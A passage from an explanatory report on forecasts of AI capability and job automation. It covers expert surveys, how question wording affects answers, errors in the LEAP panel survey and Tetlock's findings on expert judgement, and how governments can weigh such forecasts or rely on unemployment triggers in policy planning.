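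AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers. These differ slightly from the figures above because the figures come from curves fitted to each person's answers. The second column and the last two columns come from different respondents.

| When could machines do the work of | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
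| A truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| A surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| An AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |
| Every task | 40 | 10% | 30% within 40 years |

Respondents predicted that AI research would be automated ten years after every task had been, although AI research is made up of tasks. They also thought machines were a thousand times more likely to do every task within 20 years than to do every occupation in that time.

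The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations appeared again in later surveys. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ but suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about all occupations had first considered four specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about whether employers would use the machines.

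The order of the questions seems a likely cause, because people can easily imagine machines doing "every task" in the abstract but find it much harder to imagine one replacing a surgeon. If so, it is unclear which answer is better, since thinking about real jobs may either correct careless optimism or encourage people to list obstacles that software will soon overcome.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

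The surveys also included an experiment on how to ask for a date. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, such as the number of years until a 50% chance. The others received fixed years and supplied probabilities, such as the chance within 20 years. A person with consistent beliefs should give answers that fit the same curve under either method.

Survey respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a number of years gave 40 years for a 50% chance that machines could do every task, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. One possible reason is that people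 asked "in how many years?" tend to assume the event will happen, while people asked "how likely is it?" are reminded that it may not.

Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight, and the published figure of 45 years depends on that choice. Other surveys, including Gruetzemacher and colleagues' questions about future AI systems, used only fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates. Comparing surveys that used different methods could therefore suggest a change of opinion that never happened.

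Some changes in the forecasts are too large for wording to explain. In 2022, the combined forecast was that AI could do every task in 37 years. A year later, even the method that gave the later date put it 34 years away, so AI researchers really were predicting earlier dates after ChatGPT's release.

Wording matters even more for rare events. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of almost a million. The gap would probably be smaller among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but a single surveyed probability of an extreme event still can't be taken literally.

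### A question about panellists reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts on its panel gave, on average, a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. The survey had actually asked them what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard drew attention to the scenario question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal then explained the error in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

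Suppose an expert believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average she should expect is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. The institute scores squared errors, so this is her best answer. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Someone with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% under the institute's scoring would have to believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23.

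Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

The institute corrected the wording, so the report now describes the 23% as a share of panellists. It defended the question because it wants to score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about how rapid progress has been. It also argued that the error did not much affect its five main findings. titotal accepts that one question out of 18 does not invalidate the report, but thinks the institute should have asked each expert directly for a probability and added a separate question that it could score.

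Bouchard also objects to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" one includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and Bouchard puts the chance of such capabilities by 2030 below one in a thousand. Respondents who expected less progress had no scenario to choose, and the descriptions may have encouraged others to see fairly rapid progress as normal. The software in the slow scenario has since proved much less ambitious than Bouchard thought, but the objection about the missing option still holds.

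### Tetlock on expert judgement

Forecasters in other fields also make large errors. Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Grace and colleagues note that the experts' political predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. According to a New Yorker review of the book, quoted by Daily Speculations, accuracy tended to fall as experts' self-confidence and fame rose. This would help explain why the best-known automation forecasts look worse than the average answers in surveys.

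Tetlock's later tournaments were more encouraging. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's tournament in a given year, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that they remained accurate over several years. But their record comes mainly from geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often sensible. The same expectation may have led them in 2022 to give low odds to progress that language models went on to make.

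Overconfidence is another explanation for large misses. An 80% range should contain the actual result about 80% of the time, but a 2013 study by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey found that American finance chiefs' 80% ranges for stock-market returns did so only 36% of the time. The AI Digest respondents' ranges were much more reliable for benchmarks than for AI revenue. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, 41 of 157 experts gave a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one uncertain event in the near future.

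Practice and feedback seem to reduce overconfidence. Moore, Swift and Minster (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that tournament forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those forecasters learned the results of many questions within months, whereas someone who predicts employment in 2050 may never learn the result. Overconfidence makes forecast ranges too narrow on both sides, so it can explain large errors in either direction, but not why forecasts of job losses have mostly predicted faster losses than occurred.

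## How much weight to give these forecasts in policy and risk planning

Governments have to plan for automation before anyone can check the accuracy of most forecasts about it. They have cited such forecasts for more than a decade, and officials, journalists and campaigners have often treated estimates of what machines could do as estimates of job losses.

### The 47% figure in government reports

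*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016) cites researchers' estimates that between 9% and 47% of jobs are threatened over the next decade or two. The upper figure came from Frey and Osborne, according to their institute, the Oxford Martin School (2016). The report also notes that about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear. Losing 47% of jobs evenly over ten years would add about 1.2 percentage points to that quarterly rate. Whether the economy could absorb these losses would depend on how many new jobs appeared and whether the people who lost work could easily change occupation.

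The staff recommended better education, retraining and stronger unemployment insurance, and wrote that most of their strategies would matter "regardless of AI-driven automation", so their advice hardly depended on whether the 9% or the 47% estimate was right. It depended more on which jobs were at risk, which the staff expected to be mostly low-paid jobs held by less educated people. A government that retrained only those workers would have missed the office workers whose work language models can now do. The administration left office a month later, before it could carry out its proposals.

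The Bank of England also used Frey and Osborne's method, according to the New Statesman. Fortune (2018) describes the Bank's 2015 study as a forecast that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American jobs could be lost by 2035, although the method does not produce a date. British employment has since grown from about 31 million to about 34 million, with nine years left until 2035. The World Bank's 2016 World Development Report applied Frey and Osborne's scores to developing countries and found about two thirds of jobs susceptible to automation. Its economists also published lower estimates that allowed for slower adoption in poorer countries, which is a sensible correction for anyone planning for job losses.

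In Finland the figure entered the debate about basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no means test or duty to work. A 2014 study by the Finnish research institute ETLA put a third of the country's jobs at risk, according to Eurofound. The New Statesman reports that Olli Kangas, one of the chief architects of Finland's basic income trial, cited Frey and Osborne. Ville-Veikko Pulkka had also worked on the trial's design, according to BIEN (2017), a network that promotes research on basic income. He later wrote a paper on whether basic income could stabilise a digital economy, and began its discussion of working life with Frey and Osborne's study.

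*From idea to experiment* (Kangas, 2016) lists more modest official aims for the trial: adapting social security to changes in working life, strengthening incentives to work and reducing bureaucracy. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people. The trial could show how they responded to money they would keep if they found work, but not how a basic income would function in a country that had lost a third of its jobs. Frey opposes a universal payment and told the New Statesman that he prefers a negative income tax, which tops up only low incomes.

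### From exposure to lost jobs

In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund published *Gen-AI* (2024), a staff note in which Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that AI exposure affected almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies. They thought AI might harm about half of those jobs in advanced economies and make the rest more productive. Some news reports opened with a stronger claim. SiliconANGLE's *IMF* (2024) began by describing the 40% as jobs that AI was "set to disrupt", although it later quoted the note's more careful wording. Central Banking's *Generative AI set to profoundly change workforce* began with a warning that AI might displace very large numbers of workers. A finance minister who read only these openings could have planned for a fall in tax revenue that the note did not forecast.

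Staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders made the same leap. For the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 O*NET tasks by how far AI and other machines could automate them within ten years. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the job. The total was 97 million American jobs displaced, including those of 89% of fast-food workers and 40% of registered nurses.

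Converting an exposure score into a number of displaced workers ignores how widely employers adopt the technology. In the invented example of 10,000 lease checkers, a one-for-one conversion of 60% exposure would predict 6,000 lost jobs, but 2,000 were displaced and employment rose. Fast Company (2025) adds that the total leaves out new kinds of work, and that a whole job can survive if a task taking up a tenth of the worker's time resists automation.

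The staff acknowledged "tremendous uncertainty" and called their result one potential future. They also cited Amodei's warning, a McKinsey estimate of the working time that AI could automate and a Goldman Sachs figure of 300 million jobs worldwide. These numbers measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. The staff proposed a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and seats for workers on company boards, among other measures. They justified these proposals partly by pointing to five decades of weak wage growth, an argument that does not depend on the 97 million figure.

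Senators presented two bills in autumn 2026 as preparation for job losses that had not yet happened. One, described in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a federal trust fund for workers and job seekers. The other, from Senator Ron Wyden, would expand unemployment benefits. The size of the fund and the conditions for paying benefits depend on what the bills' supporters expect, though neither bill needs an exact forecast of job losses.

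### Adjusting a forecast in five steps

A planner who has to use an automation forecast can adjust it as follows:

1. Work out whether it predicts capability, adoption or employment.
2. Find out how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, preferably ones from the same source.
3. Adjust the number by the typical error.
4. Widen the range, especially if the record is short.
5. Check whether any value in the range would change the decision.

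In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers expected the share of tasks that machines do mainly by themselves to rise from 22% to 34% by 2030. This is a forecast of adoption, so the relevant comparison is with the Forum's earlier adoption forecasts, and its series on machines' share of work has run long enough to try this.

Dividing the actual rise by the expected rise gives the share of each earlier forecast that came true. The last column is that share multiplied by the 12 points now expected.

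| Earlier forecast | Expected rise | Actual rise | Ratio | Implied machine share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2018 for 2022 | 13 points | 5 points | 0.38 | 27% |
| Made in 2018 for 2025 | More than 21 points | About 8 points | Below 0.38 | Below 27% |
| Made in 2020 for 2025, checked in 2023 | About 8 points by then | 1 point | 0.12 | 23% |

The second row uses an announcement by the World Economic Forum (2018) that machines would do more than half of all tasks by 2025. The actual rise in that row counts half of the work that people and machines did together in 2025 as done by machines. The third row assumes that employers expected steady progress towards their 2025 figure. The Forum acknowledged in *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) that businesses were automating more slowly than they had anticipated.

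The first row gives the best single estimate, 27%, because its forecast had reached its target date and the question had not changed. But one series is weak evidence for any correction, and its three forecasts are close to a single test because they overlap in time and come from the same organisation. Respondents were guessing, and an error of two points in the 2023 figure would move the first ratio to 0.23 or 0.54. Employers gave all the answers behind the first and third rows before they had much experience of generative AI.

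A reasonable range might therefore run from 23% to 38%. The low end repeats the worst result in the table. The high end assumes that machines' share rises by a third more than employers now expect, since executives have recently underestimated how many firms would use AI. The figure of a third is a judgement, and another planner could defend a different one.

Suppose a college will expand a course on supervising automated systems if machines are likely to do more than 25% of tasks by 2030. The original forecast of 34% is above that threshold. The adjusted estimate is too, but its range includes values below 25%, so the college might start with a few extra places. If the course would pay for itself even if machines did only 23% of tasks, the college can go ahead without worrying about the forecast. A planner who wants to know how many jobs will disappear also needs estimates of demand and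 new work, each with its own error.

### When a doubtful forecast still justifies spending

A forecaster's poor record is a reason to rely more on other evidence, but it does not show that the predicted event is impossible. No decade since the 1960s has brought the lasting mass unemployment that "The Triple Revolution" predicted. Under a crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if an event has not happened in n equal periods, the chance that it will happen in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Six decades without the event give 1/8, or 12.5%, which shows how little six observations can rule out. The rule assumes that every probability was equally plausible before the first decade and that the next decade will resemble the others. The second assumption is doubtful now that machines can do much more.

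How much a government should spend depends on what it would lose by being wrong. As an invented example, suppose it sees a 10% chance of large job losses within five years and is considering two measures.

| | Modernise the computers that pay benefits | Subsidise wages across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.2 billion | $60 billion |
| Harm avoided if the losses come | $5 billion | $200 billion |
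| Expected harm avoided at a 10% chance | $0.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance at which the measure breaks even | 4% | 30% |

A measure is worth its cost if the probability of the losses is greater than the cost divided by the harm the measure would avoid. At a probability of 10%, the new computers are worth their cost, and they still would be if the government halved that figure to 5% because of the forecasters' poor record. The subsidy is not worth its cost at 10% and would break even only at 30%.

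The calculation leaves out benefits that do not depend on AI. Faster payments would help in any recession, which lowers the probability at which the computers break even. Job losses also hurt people without savings most, so a government may reasonably count a dollar of avoided harm as worth more than a dollar of tax. These considerations could justify a measure that narrowly fails, but the subsidy's expected benefit is only a third of its cost.

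Finland faced a similar choice. Its government set aside €20 million for a basic income trial. According to Kangas's *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*, a nationwide basic income of €550 a month, with no change to the tax system, would have created a deficit of about €11 billion, a fifth of the state budget. Even a small chance of later needing a basic income could justify spending €20 million to learn more about one, but not running a deficit 550 times that amount.

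### Plans that depend on what AI can do

Forecasts of mass job losses have mostly been too early, while most forecasts of software's abilities since 2021 have been too late. A labour ministry should therefore usually plan for large job losses to come later than forecast, and a body preparing for dangerous AI abilities should plan for them to come earlier than forecast.

Automation changes national employment only after thousands of firms have bought the technology, reorganised their work and decided not to replace staff who leave. A single attacker with a capable system can do serious damage without having to deal with unions, customers or old equipment. Slow adoption therefore gives a labour ministry extra time to prepare, but gives much less to people defending a power grid against hackers.

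Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to strengthen banks against attacks run by AI, and an expert panel's median forecast is that AI will have the necessary hacking ability in 24 months. If the ability arrives in half that time, the defences will be six months late even if work starts now, so the regulator should not wait. If it starts too early, the banks will pay for protection some months before they need it. Forecasts about jobs are more likely to be wrong in the other direction, with change coming later than predicted. If a ministry expects clerks to lose their work in 24 months and persuades them to retrain at once, but the change takes six years, many will have given up years of pay unnecessarily.

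The covering letter to the 2016 White House report also included a capability forecast. Five senior officials wrote that machines were unlikely to match or exceed humans in broad intelligence within 20 years. A safety planner who accepted this would have seen little reason to hurry before the 2030s, but *AI 2027* forecasts AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

Planners should not bring every predicted date forward, because forecasts about robots and forecasts by AI company leaders have more often been too early. The evidence about software also covers only a few years of unusually rapid progress. If progress slows, moving dates forward will make safety plans premature, though that error is tolerable when the defence costs little. Earlier capability also does not imply equally early job losses, since economists disagree much more about AI's economic effects than about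 its rate of progress.

### Acting on forecasts or on measured triggers

A government can also pass a law in advance that takes effect only when a published statistic reaches a set level. Part of Wyden's bill works this way. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) likewise describes the extension as depending on a jump in the jobless rate. This part of the law would cost almost nothing if the predicted job losses never came, and it would still help the unemployed if unemployment rose for some other reason.

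The main objection is that such triggers fire too late. In an endorsement included in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, recalls watching internet policy arrive "years after the consequences did". An 8.5% threshold is open to this criticism because American unemployment is 4%. In a labour force of about 170 million, another 7.65 million people would have to become unemployed before the longer benefits began. If the rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point each month, it would take 18 months to reach the threshold.

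The trigger might not fire at all, because economists expect many displaced workers to stop looking for work, and such people do not count as unemployed. If half of the 7.65 million who lost their jobs left the labour force, the unemployment rate would reach only 6.4%.

Lawmakers can choose a more sensitive measure. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed starting payments when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In the example, payments would start in the third month, after about 1.3 million people had become unemployed. But a more sensitive trigger gives more false alarms. Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in mid-2024, and no recession followed. A false alarm that starts temporary payments costs fairly little, while one that starts a new tax or closes a training programme is harder to undo.

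Lawmakers who want to respond specifically to AI need a measure that separates it from other causes of job loss, and layoff reports are a poor choice. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three American states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, and that employers cited AI for 21% of the cuts they announced nationally in the first 11 months of 2026. A policy triggered by 10,000 AI-related cuts a month would have been inactive from August to October and active in November. Such figures also miss jobs that employers never fill. Even fewer employers would answer honestly if doing so could lead to a tax on the company.

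Unemployment in exposed occupations depends less on employers' explanations, but it can also mislead. Frank and colleagues found that these occupations' usual advantage in unemployment began to shrink in early 2022, so a trigger based on unemployment might have fired before ChatGPT was released. It could also miss graduates who never get a first job, the group for whom the evidence of an AI effect is strongest. Payroll records broken down by age would show that problem sooner, although interest rates and remote work could still affect them.

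The choice between forecasts and triggers should depend on how long a measure takes to work. An agency with modern computers can extend benefits within weeks, so it can wait for a trigger. Training teachers or building a new benefit system takes years, so a government has to start on the basis of a forecast. It can also combine the two, preparing the computers and the law now because of a 10% risk, and waiting for the statistics before it pays out large sums.

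### Which surveys deserve more weight

Better data would improve both forecasts and triggers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two US senators, one from each party, are pressing for it. A New York bill would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, and its supporters urged the governor in August to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). If the state collected reports from the same companies each year, researchers could compare them with payroll records and see which employers' expectations were accurate enough to use.

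Planners should give more weight to surveys that ask people about something they know and later check the answers. A survey does both if it asks finance chiefs to forecast their own companies' headcount for the next year, then asks the same companies a year later what happened. Polls about jobs across the whole economy do neither.

The question should also cover only one step between a machine being capable of a task and the number of jobs changing. For its 2023 edition, the World Economic Forum asked employers what proportion of time spent on each task "cannot be automated" and is "thus spent by your human workforce". Employers whose staff do work that a machine could do cannot answer this correctly, because it combines a question about capability with one about adoption. Asking the two questions separately would solve the problem.

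Survey results should remain comparable across years when the wording of a question changes. When the Forum added work that people and machines do together, it could have asked half of the respondents the old question and the rest the new one. The difference between the two groups' answers would have shown how to compare 2025 with earlier years, and the 2020 forecast could now be scored clearly.

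Organisations should publish the respondents' own answers alongside any national or global total, because scaling the answers up can change the result more than the answers themselves do. The Forum warns that its 2025 totals cover 1.18 billion workers, only a subset of the world's workforce, but headlines about 92 million lost jobs usually omit this. Respondents should also give probabilities or ranges. If an executive expects no change but sees a 10% chance of halving her staff, telling a planner both is much more useful than answering only "no change".
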